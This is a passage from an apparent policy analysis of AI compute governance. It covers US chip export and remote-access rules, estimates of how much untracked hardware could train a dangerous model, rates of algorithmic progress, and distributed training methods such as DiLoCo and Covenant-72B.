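Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the 30% efficiency assumed earlier, that many chips would take 14 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but only 51 days for a run of 10^24, the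 size that one published treaty proposal would ban. The American threshold could therefore obstruct frontier training, but not every run that worries supporters of a treaty.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that work together over a network. This partly answers the auditors' complaint of 2000, because an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing linked hardware among buildings. A customer might still rent smaller amounts from unconnected operators, but it would then have to train across separate sites or settle for smaller runs.

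BIS now also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. Chip factories and packaging companies also face tighter rules on whose designs they may make, which should make it harder for Chinese designers to get advanced chips made abroad.

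The rule is too new for anyone to measure its effect on training. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule came out. This suggests that data center operators take the rule seriously, but some of that business may move elsewhere or resume under license.

### Two futures for the compute gap

Rhodium Group modeled how American policy could change the gap by 2030. In one scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the large US cloud companies. In the other, the government enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licenses for H200 sales to China. The table gives the ratio of all AI compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms in 2030.

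| US policy | Weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | Strong growth in Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Deal on remote access | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In the model, strict enforcement doubles the 2027 gap from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030, the gap depends heavily on how many chips China can make. Strict enforcement with strong growth in Chinese chipmaking leaves the same gap as a deal with weak growth. Rhodium Group thinks a policy somewhere between the two is most likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

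The main dispute over the controls is whether they speed up Chinese chipmaking, and the model cannot settle it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter rules push China toward self-reliance and that selling it chips would keep it dependent. Supporters of strict controls reply that even a temporary lead could be decisive if AI systems soon begin to build their own successors. Both sides could be right, because controls that speed up Chinese chipmaking may still achieve their purpose first if catching up takes many years.

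### Applying the Stanford test to AI chips

For AI chips, L is the computing power that a restricted country or group can assemble despite the rules, and U is the least that the feared training run requires. The number of sites is a better guide to the difficulty of tracking AI chips than the number of chips, because the chips mostly work in large groups and an inspector who finds one data center has found thousands of them. Counting chips alone would make L seem very high already, since Nvidia sold about 4 million H100s and H200s in three years and the 1995 study expected tracking to become difficult at 200 to several thousand units.

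Improvised clusters, such as groups of gaming cards, are also less suited to AI training than to many of the calculations that worried officials in the 1990s. Today's advanced AI chips depend on a handful of manufacturers, whereas dozens of independent companies made personal computers in the 1990s. These differences keep L lower than you would expect from the total amount of hardware in the world.

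How low L stays also depends on how much governments are willing to do, as the auditors pointed out in 1998. A government can make more hardware controllable by requiring resellers to keep records, inspecting foreign data centers and prosecuting smugglers. It may find this worth the expense for frontier AI, even though earlier governments would not pay to track workstations.

If the goal is to keep China behind the leading American developers, U grows with the frontier, recently by a factor of about five a year. A limit can keep working as long as the compute needed to match the best models grows faster than China's supply. The supercomputer controls lacked this advantage, because the speed a country needed for a particular weapons calculation did not rise when American laboratories bought faster machines.

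Preventing anyone from training a model above a fixed level of danger is much closer to the problem of the 1990s, because L rises and U does not. With 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, the Horinger site would have the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. If its Huawei chips trained as efficiently as Nvidia's, which is a generous assumption, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under six weeks. At half that efficiency, the run would still take less than three months.

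Even at Rhodium Group's widest gap, with China at one-seventeenth of the American level, China would have enough chips for a large training run. The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's estimates of the world total and its distribution. One-seventeenth of that is over 800,000, about 20 times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. The American stock will probably be much larger by 2030, so the same ratio would leave China with even more. Export controls can therefore keep a rival far behind and still leave it with ample hardware for a run that a treaty might forbid.

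Export controls also leave developers in the exporting country free to train whatever they like. Some supporters see the controls as a step toward restraint at home. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic believes the United States can slow its own frontier development only if China slows down too. Strict export controls might give the United States time to slow down, but they would not require any American company to do so.

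## Whether existing hardware is already enough for frontier training

The world has enough AI chips to train a model as capable as today's best, because the developers of those models used some of them. A government trying to restrict training worries specifically that someone could complete a forbidden run on hardware that inspectors have missed, such as a hidden data center, a few servers in an office or a single gaming card. Whether they could depends partly on their goal, since matching the best model may take far more computing than building one just good enough to do a particular kind of harm.

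### A moving frontier or a fixed level of danger

The frontier advances whenever someone builds a better model, so a developer whose stock of chips never grows will eventually fall behind. But a model behind the frontier can remain dangerous. If it can guide a novice through making a deadly pathogen, it can still do so after better models come out.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It inferred the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 was not the best model available, and the same issue reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch AI's capability index. A copy of GLM 5.3 would do little to help a company overtake Anthropic, but it could greatly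 help a criminal attack people whose browsers are out of date.

Better models still matter to the criminal's targets. Firefox's developers could use one to find flaws earlier or deliver patches faster, which would reduce the damage from the same attacks. The danger from a fixed level of hacking skill therefore depends partly on which models defenders have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that defenders can always keep up. They cite biological weapons as a possible case where attack is cheap and defense is infeasibly hard. Even where defense eventually wins, they expect a period in which models can attack important systems that nobody has yet secured.

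How much compute it takes to train a dangerous model depends on how broadly one defines danger. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe directly, can substantially help to develop another model that can, or could be modified to do either. This definition includes models that look harmless on release, so it probably lowers the training compute needed to produce a model that counts as dangerous.

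That amount, R, is measured in FLOP. Nobody knows its value, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP because they expect smaller runs to be safe with 2025 methods. They note that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. A government has to choose a value for R despite this uncertainty, and its choice largely determines whether existing hardware counts as enough.

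### The largest runs so far

Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, puts the highest at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The previous record in Epoch AI's data was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

Many of these numbers are rough estimates. Developers sometimes publish a figure, but Epoch AI often has to work it out from the model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. If those details are missing too, it may compare the model's test scores with those of other models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives the margin of error as a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. With a factor of 10, the true figure for GPT-6 Astra could be anywhere from about 10^26 to 10^28. About half of the notable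 models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run may already have taken place.

Much smaller runs have produced strong models. Scher and colleagues estimated that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a three-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. More compute does not always produce a clearly better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

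The figures also cover only the final model. Transformer reports that leading companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find which training methods work. A secret project that had to develop its own methods would need chips for these experiments too. A group that copied a published method could skip much of this work. So R is too low for an original project but may be about right for an imitator.

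### How long a run takes

To find how long a run takes, divide its size by the work the hardware does each year. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so if an H100 achieves 40% of its peak speed, its yearly output, c, is

c = 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.6 × 10^6 ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 8,000 chip-years, or 8,000 chips running for one year. The table applies the same calculation to five sets of hardware. The last column is for a run the size of the GPT-6 Astra estimate.

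| Hardware | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 380 years | 3,800 years | 38,000 years | 350,000 years |
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 4,700 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 75 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 7.5 years |
| Colossus 2 (1.5 million H100-equivalents) | 28 minutes | 5 hours | 2 days | 18 days |

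The times for Colossus 2 and the gaming card are both too short. Nobody could divide a small run efficiently among 1.5 million chips, and a card with 32 GB of memory cannot hold a large model while training it. An older card rated at 165 trillion FLOP per second would need 48,000 years for the 10^26 run.

Different efficiency assumptions change these times, but not the general picture. At the 30% that Sastry and colleagues assumed, every run would take a third longer. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, assuming that the trainer uses 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit, and achieves half of the peak speed. Under those assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years instead of five, but 10^26 would still take two centuries.

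Whether five years is too long depends on what else is changing. Developers have been lengthening their runs, and this accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. In a race, however, a very long run is a mistake, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose progress multiplies what a fixed budget can achieve by e^g each year. A run of T years that has to end on a given date must use the technology available T years earlier, so what it achieves is proportional to

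T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. If chips get 49% better per dollar each year and new methods cut the compute needed to a third each year (the historical rate Scher and colleagues cite), g is about 1.5 and the best length is eight months.

A treaty that stopped progress in both chips and methods would reduce g to nearly zero, so a patient group would lose little by running old hardware for years until the chips wore out. A five-year run makes no commercial sense today, but it might make sense for a government that expected the ban to last for decades.

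### How much hardware can go untracked

The same arithmetic gives a limit on how much hardware inspectors can afford to miss. Let S be the number of chips in the world, x the share that nobody tracks and T the number of years that a secret run could last before someone discovered it. The untracked chips can together do x × S × c × T FLOP in that time. Keeping this at or below R requires

x ≤ R / (S × c × T)

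With 20 million chips, one year and an R of 10^26, x is 0.04%, so inspectors would have to account for 99.96% of the world's AI chips.

The 20 million is roughly Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a lot since. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the stock has multiplied by about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, it would reach 66 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's figure for sales growth, a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, implies a total closer to 53 million. The table uses a round 60 million for the current stock and again allows one year.

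| R (FLOP) | H100s needed for one year | Share of 20 million | Share of 60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | 0.0004% | 0.00013% |
| 10^25 | 800 | 0.004% | 0.0013% |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 0.04% | 0.013% |
| 9.4 × 10^26 | 75,000 | 0.38% | 0.13% |

An inspectorate is unlikely to be able to count 60 million chips to within 0.013%. If R is 10^24, the task looks hopeless, because 80 H100s fit in ten servers and cost about $2 million.

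The percentages can mislead, though, because they shrink as the stock grows, but the run still needs the same number of chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to locate existing chips, even if new chips will soon far outnumber them.

The formula also treats all untracked chips as if one person controlled them and had linked them together. Suppose inspectors miss 1% of the stock, or 600,000 chips, which is 75 times the number needed for a 10^26 run in a year. If 6,000 owners have 100 chips each, any one owner could complete a 10^24 run within a year, but none could come close to 10^26 alone. To pool their chips, the owners would have to find each other, agree to break the law and train across thousands of sites over slow connections. If those connections cut each chip's output to a tenth, the share that inspectors could safely miss would be ten times higher.

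Inspectors can judge the risk better from the size of the largest untracked cluster than from the total untracked share. That cluster has to stay below R / (c × T) chips, which is 8,000 for a one-year run of 10^26 FLOP and 80 for a one-year run of 10^24. Over five years, 16 chips are enough for 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose 16 H100-equivalents as the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, partly because a forbidden run would take so long on a cluster that small.

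How well governments can find clusters of these sizes is uncertain. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to be quite difficult below 100. If they are right, the inspectors' job at an R of 10^26 would be hard but perhaps manageable, because a one-year run needs a site only slightly smaller than those intelligence services could probably find. At 10^24, the clusters would be in the size range that is hardest to detect.

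### What is enough today

The existing stock as a whole is more than enough for both goals. Sixty million H100-equivalents could in principle do about 800 training runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's in a year. Much of this hardware is outside the leading developers' control. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

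Frontier training could therefore continue for some time after a ban on making new chips. In 90 days, Colossus 2 alone could complete a run five times the size of GPT-6 Astra's, which is about one more year of growth at the recent rate. Meta expects to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028, but a production ban could prevent that. Developers would eventually lack the hardware for larger runs, but they could keep repeating runs of 10^26 FLOP for as long as the chips lasted.

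The chips that remain untracked are probably enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run, although the evidence is indirect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $26,000 each, that would buy about 115,000 H100s, or 14 times the number needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year. If all of them were in one cluster, they could match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra in eight months. SemiAnalysis's estimate of diverted chips, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, is about ten times as large.

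Smuggled chips are hidden from American officials, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are or be able to find out. If China joined a treaty and wanted it to work, it could help locate some of today's untracked compute fairly quickly. These chips would also be the obvious ones for China to use first if it decided to cheat after joining.

A state could also hide a data center. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker in Colorado. Its diesel generators could probably power about 10,000 of the most advanced AI chips, but a long training run would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and someone would notice the deliveries. Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, they could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under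 ten months, using fewer than 300 truckloads of fuel.

According to the same page, states could find every relevant data center as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent anyone from secretly matching the frontier. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's takes about 300,000 H100s for 90 days, and if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a secret project will need five times as many chips next year to match them. A bunker with 10,000 chips cannot keep up. But if 10^26 FLOP is enough to produce a dangerous model, that bunker, which states may fail to detect, is already big enough and will remain so however far ahead the leading companies get.

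A single small cluster, such as 16 H100s, is far too small for a 10^26 FLOP training run. It also lacks the memory for the largest models. At 16 bytes per parameter, its 1,280 GB can hold about 80 billion parameters during training, whereas a trillion-parameter model would need 200 H100s. A 10^24 FLOP run is just about possible, but it would take two to five years and the model would have to fit in memory.

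Modifying an existing model is much easier. Scher and colleagues would limit further training of models that predate the treaty to 10^23 FLOP. They counted between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with weights that anyone can download. Sixteen H100s could reach the 10^23 limit in about six months, or in 73 days under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed. Memory is still an obstacle for the largest models, but less demanding methods adjust only a small part of a model. If a released model is already close to dangerous, a small business could obtain enough computing for the last step.

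Restricting training hardware cannot prevent the danger from a model that is already public. If GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox are the level of danger to prevent, it is too late to do so by restricting training, because running the model takes only a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train it.

A single consumer machine is not enough for frontier training, or for any training run that current proposals would ban. An RTX 5090 can do about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, so it would need 28 years to train even the European Commission's small example model. Barnett thinks that compute-based controls would probably become unworkable if one such card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The card could do so within a year only if R, the compute needed to train such a model, were at most about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

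## How far the hardware requirement could fall

R, the compute needed to train a dangerous model, depends on the methods a developer knows. Scher and colleagues proposed their limit of 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods in mind, and a developer with better methods could train the same model with less compute. Improvements to today's language models lower R gradually, but a different kind of algorithm, perhaps one closer to the brain's, might lower it suddenly. Distributed training doesn't change R, but it could let a developer combine many clusters that are each too small to complete the run alone.

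### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability, and most estimates of it also include the effect of better training data. If reaching a certain test score took 10^24 FLOP last year and takes a quarter of that now, methods have become four times as efficient. Researchers usually infer the rate from models released for other reasons, because developers don't retrain the same model every year to measure it.

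Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes two ways to estimate how fast the compute requirement falls. One is to choose a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a trend line to their compute over time. The other is to fit an equation that relates many models' scores to their compute and release dates, then use it to calculate how much compute a year of progress replaces. Data for both methods is scarce because many developers don't publish their training compute and tests soon become too easy to compare new models with old ones.

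The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to a summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is almost a threefold gain in efficiency each year. The estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Ho now says this assumption is clearly false and that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one.

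Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The upper figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, who is also the treaty proposal's lead author, fitted a trend line to the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at each of a dozen levels of capability. The slowest line showed a gain of 2.1 times a year and the fastest 30,000, which suggests that a few odd models can distort the results. An average weighted towards the levels with better data came to 57 times a year, and the median was 16. Scher's own estimate for the following year was lower than 60, at 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

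A critic called the method unreliable because its results varied widely, but then made a forecast that implied a 13-fold gain over the next year. Ho's best guess is a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

The low and high estimates partly measure different things. Scher's includes post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain equivalent to about ten times as much training compute. Some of that gain requires more compute each time someone uses the model. Scher compares two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, but it also wrote much longer answers, which take more compute to produce.

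Scher also measured how fast developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. They can do this by distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with only 3% of the larger model's training compute. A group copying an existing public model could use distillation, so Scher's higher rates may be a fair guide to how fast its compute needs would fall. A group trying to reach a level of danger that no model has reached yet would have no such model to distill, and a treaty that stopped large training runs would keep anyone from building one.

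### When a small cluster would be enough

If efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, the time until hardware can do G times as much as it can now is

years = ln G / ln a

With today's methods, 16 H100s would need 500 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. For them to get the same result in one year, training would have to become 500 times as efficient, which would take 5.7 years if efficiency tripled every year and 1.5 years if it grew 60-fold every year. A single RTX 5090 gaming card would need a gain of about 38,000-fold. The table shows how long each would take to become sufficient, assuming the hardware itself never improves.

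| Yearly gain in efficiency | 16 H100s, for a 10^26 FLOP result | One RTX 5090, for a 10^26 FLOP result | One RTX 5090, for a 10^24 FLOP result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 9.6 years | 5.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.7 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 20 times | 2.1 years | 3.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |

A mistake about the rate changes these times much more than a mistake about R does. At a rate of 10x per year, setting R ten times too high gives inspectors one year less than they expect. If they plan for 3x per year and the true rate is 60x, they lose more than four of the 5.7 years they expected before 16 H100s were enough.

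The gaming card's memory is another obstacle. It can hold a model with about 2 billion parameters during training, so better methods would have to shrink the model as well as the training run. Developers have done both for models with low capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They looked for the smallest training run that produced a score of at least 15%, after correcting for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Among the major developers, the smallest such run fell from about 1.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in roughly two years. The earlier run would have taken 16 H100s more than seven months, while a single RTX 5090 could do the later one in about a year.

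That 50-fold reduction is about sevenfold a year. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold, a faster rate than even Scher's highest average. But 15% is a poor score, and the smallest models may have improved more on the test than in general ability.

The best models of the period depended much more on scale. Their training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of their performance to compute. Improvements that all developers shared had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Better methods therefore helped followers reach old levels of capability with less compute, but did little to let anyone match the leaders with a small cluster.

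### Gains that depend on scale

The table assumes that a small cluster benefits from better methods as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements had each raised efficiency less than twofold, and all of them together had raised it less than tenfold. Even with published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total gain for small runs from 2012 to 2023 was below 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had found for the same period.

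Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes that help more as runs get larger. The first was the Transformer, a network design introduced in 2017 that processes all the words of a training passage at once. It replaced the LSTM, which processes them one after another. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly low level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. The second change, published in 2022, corrected how developers divided compute between making models larger and giving them more data.

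The researchers then extrapolated to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and attributed 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) to those two changes. If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from using two old ones in ever larger runs, and a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also stop that part of the progress.

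This is only limited reassurance for a treaty, because Gundlach and colleagues use "small" to mean runs of around 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP. Sixteen H100s can do 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is 15 times the size at which they expect the 3,360-fold gain. Such a cluster is large enough to benefit fully from the Transformer and the 2022 correction. Scale would hold it back only if future improvements mostly helped much larger runs, and nobody has shown that they will.

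The extrapolation is also disputed. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models with less than 10^18 FLOP, so they had to assume that the trends they saw would hold over a more than 10,000-fold range of compute. Ho and colleagues had looked in their own data for gains that grow with scale and concluded that the effect was negligible. But they compared finished models that differed in many ways, which makes such an effect hard to isolate.

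Later experiments also found slow progress in small runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Training efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain and better model design for a 3.7-fold gain. At 1.57-fold a year, it would take almost 14 years before 16 H100s could match the result of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

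The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a practical example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a project called nanochat matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes attributes a factor of six of the drop in cost to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of about 100 for better software and data, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

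The lower figures leave out much of what has improved recent models. Patel and Han did not test reinforcement learning, AI-generated data, or material that developers pay experts to write, and they acknowledge that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. A rate of 1.57 is therefore probably too low for overall progress. But it suggests that a small project working from scratch, with only public web data and published designs, would advance much more slowly than one that can learn from a strong existing model.

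### The compute needed to find better methods

Limits on hardware would slow algorithmic progress if researchers needed large clusters to make discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the experiments in each original paper took. The experiments in the Transformer paper together took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could do in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible amount, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and did not require training a whole model.

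If a law had limited every research group to eight H100s, about half of the 36 discoveries would still have been possible. A limit on total compute equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have had a similar effect. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. By the same reasoning, American export controls will probably not stop Chinese researchers from improving their methods.

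These figures leave out some of the compute behind each discovery. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and a method that works in a small model may need compute-intensive tests before anyone trusts it in a large one. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. Barnett also found that, among discoveries that took a significant amount of compute, the total compute behind a discovery grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median discovery will take 10^24 FLOP and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. A limit of 16 H100s would then hinder research much more than it would have in the past.

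Researchers might adapt to such a limit, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that recent discoveries may have favored large runs because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited large clusters. Barnett thinks strict limits could turn researchers toward methods that take little compute to develop and work well in small models. Such methods would undermine a limit on cluster size, so some treaty proposals would also restrict research on efficiency.

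### Training across many sites

Ordinary training works badly over long distances because every chip has to wait for the slowest at each step. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, a method that needs much less communication. Each site trains its own full copy of the model on its own share of the data for a number of steps. The sites then combine the changes each copy has made since the shared starting point into one update, and continue from the new version.

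The original method still made every site wait for the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes that wait. A central program collects changes to the model from whichever groups of chips are ready, gives more weight to changes from groups that have processed more data, and sends back the updated model a piece at a time. If some chips fail, the others keep training.

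Google mainly wanted to keep huge data centers running when parts break down. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, conventional training did useful work only 40% of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Splitting the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86%. The team also trained real models on roughly a thousand chips and reports that they performed about as well as models trained the usual way, so the method appears to reduce quality little, at least at that scale. Because the simulation tested how well the method handles broken chips, it is weak evidence about training across hundreds of small sites with slow internet connections.

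The best example is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained over the ordinary internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without the organizers' approval and earn rewards for contributing compute. To reduce traffic, each participant trained for 30 steps before sending anything, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the parameters, rounded to two bits each (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The software saved the unsent changes, reduced them slightly, and added them to the next round's so that small changes could accumulate.

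Each update would have been about 290 GB if sent in full, and uploading it would have taken nearly 40 minutes on a gigabit connection. Compression reduced it to about 2 GB, which would take 16 seconds, although each participant also had to download the others' updates.

The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 65.5% for LLM360 K2 and 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, two conventionally trained models of similar size. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, slightly behind K2's 82.9% and Llama 2's 84.3%. Meta used almost twice as much training text, so the result is impressive for a group with no data center. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and methods make the comparison imperfect. Better data could have hidden a loss of efficiency from training over the internet.

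The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula (6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens). That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-trained model with 10 billion parameters, but only about a two-thousandth of the estimate for the frontier model GPT-6 Astra. It is also about half of the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so internet training has come close to the sizes a strict treaty would forbid.

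The participants also used data-center chips rather than consumer hardware. The organizers expected each to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together are about as fast as 18 H100s. That is slightly above the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. Each participant needed this much hardware partly because a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 1.15 terabytes of memory during training, at 16 bytes per parameter. Compression reduces the data participants send each other, but each must still hold the whole model, so this method does not let a large number of gaming cards replace a server. Other methods can split one model among sites, but the sites then have to exchange data much more often.

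Memory therefore limits the size of the model that small clusters can train together, and the number of clusters limits the total compute of the run. To complete 10^26 FLOP in a year, a developer would need 500 clusters of 16 H100s, even if training across distant sites caused no loss of efficiency. Under the same assumption, five clusters would be enough for 10^24 FLOP. This is a serious problem for a treaty with a low training threshold, because a handful of clusters of permitted size could together exceed that threshold.

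### Algorithms closer to the brain

The estimates above assume that developers keep improving current kinds of models. Byrnes expects a different kind of algorithm to replace them eventually, and he thinks it may need very little hardware. His main evidence is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

In 2023, Steven Byrnes used the brain's activity to estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need to run. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signal a second. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second, which Byrnes narrows to between 10^13 and 10^14. If a computer can do the work of one signal with one arithmetic operation, 10^14 operations per second (FLOP/s) should be enough. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022, performs 8.3 × 10^13.

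Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has gone further and suggested that human-level intelligence could run on a home computer from 1995. Such a machine could perform perhaps 10^8 operations a second, about a millionth of Byrnes's figure. Evidence from the brain's activity cannot support so low a number, because reaching it would require an algorithm about a million times more efficient than the brain, and no one has shown that such an algorithm exists.

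Byrnes's critics object that a count of signals is a poor measure of a graphics card's workload. Only a few of the brain's connections are active at any moment, but a graphics card works best on full blocks of numbers. One critic estimated that calculating the inactive connections too would take about 10^17 FLOP per second, or more than a thousand RTX 4090s. Memory could be an even greater problem, because storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 TB and an RTX 4090 has 24 GB.

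Byrnes replies that a program would not have to copy the brain neuron by neuron. The brain may use hundreds of neurons to do what a programmer could write as one short routine, and he suspects that counting synapses overstates its capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. At one byte per synapse, that would still leave 100 GB to 1 terabyte, more than a gaming card holds. But the exact synapse count matters less if he is right that programmers can find a more compact design. His argument makes it plausible that modest hardware could run a human-level AI, but it does not identify the algorithm.

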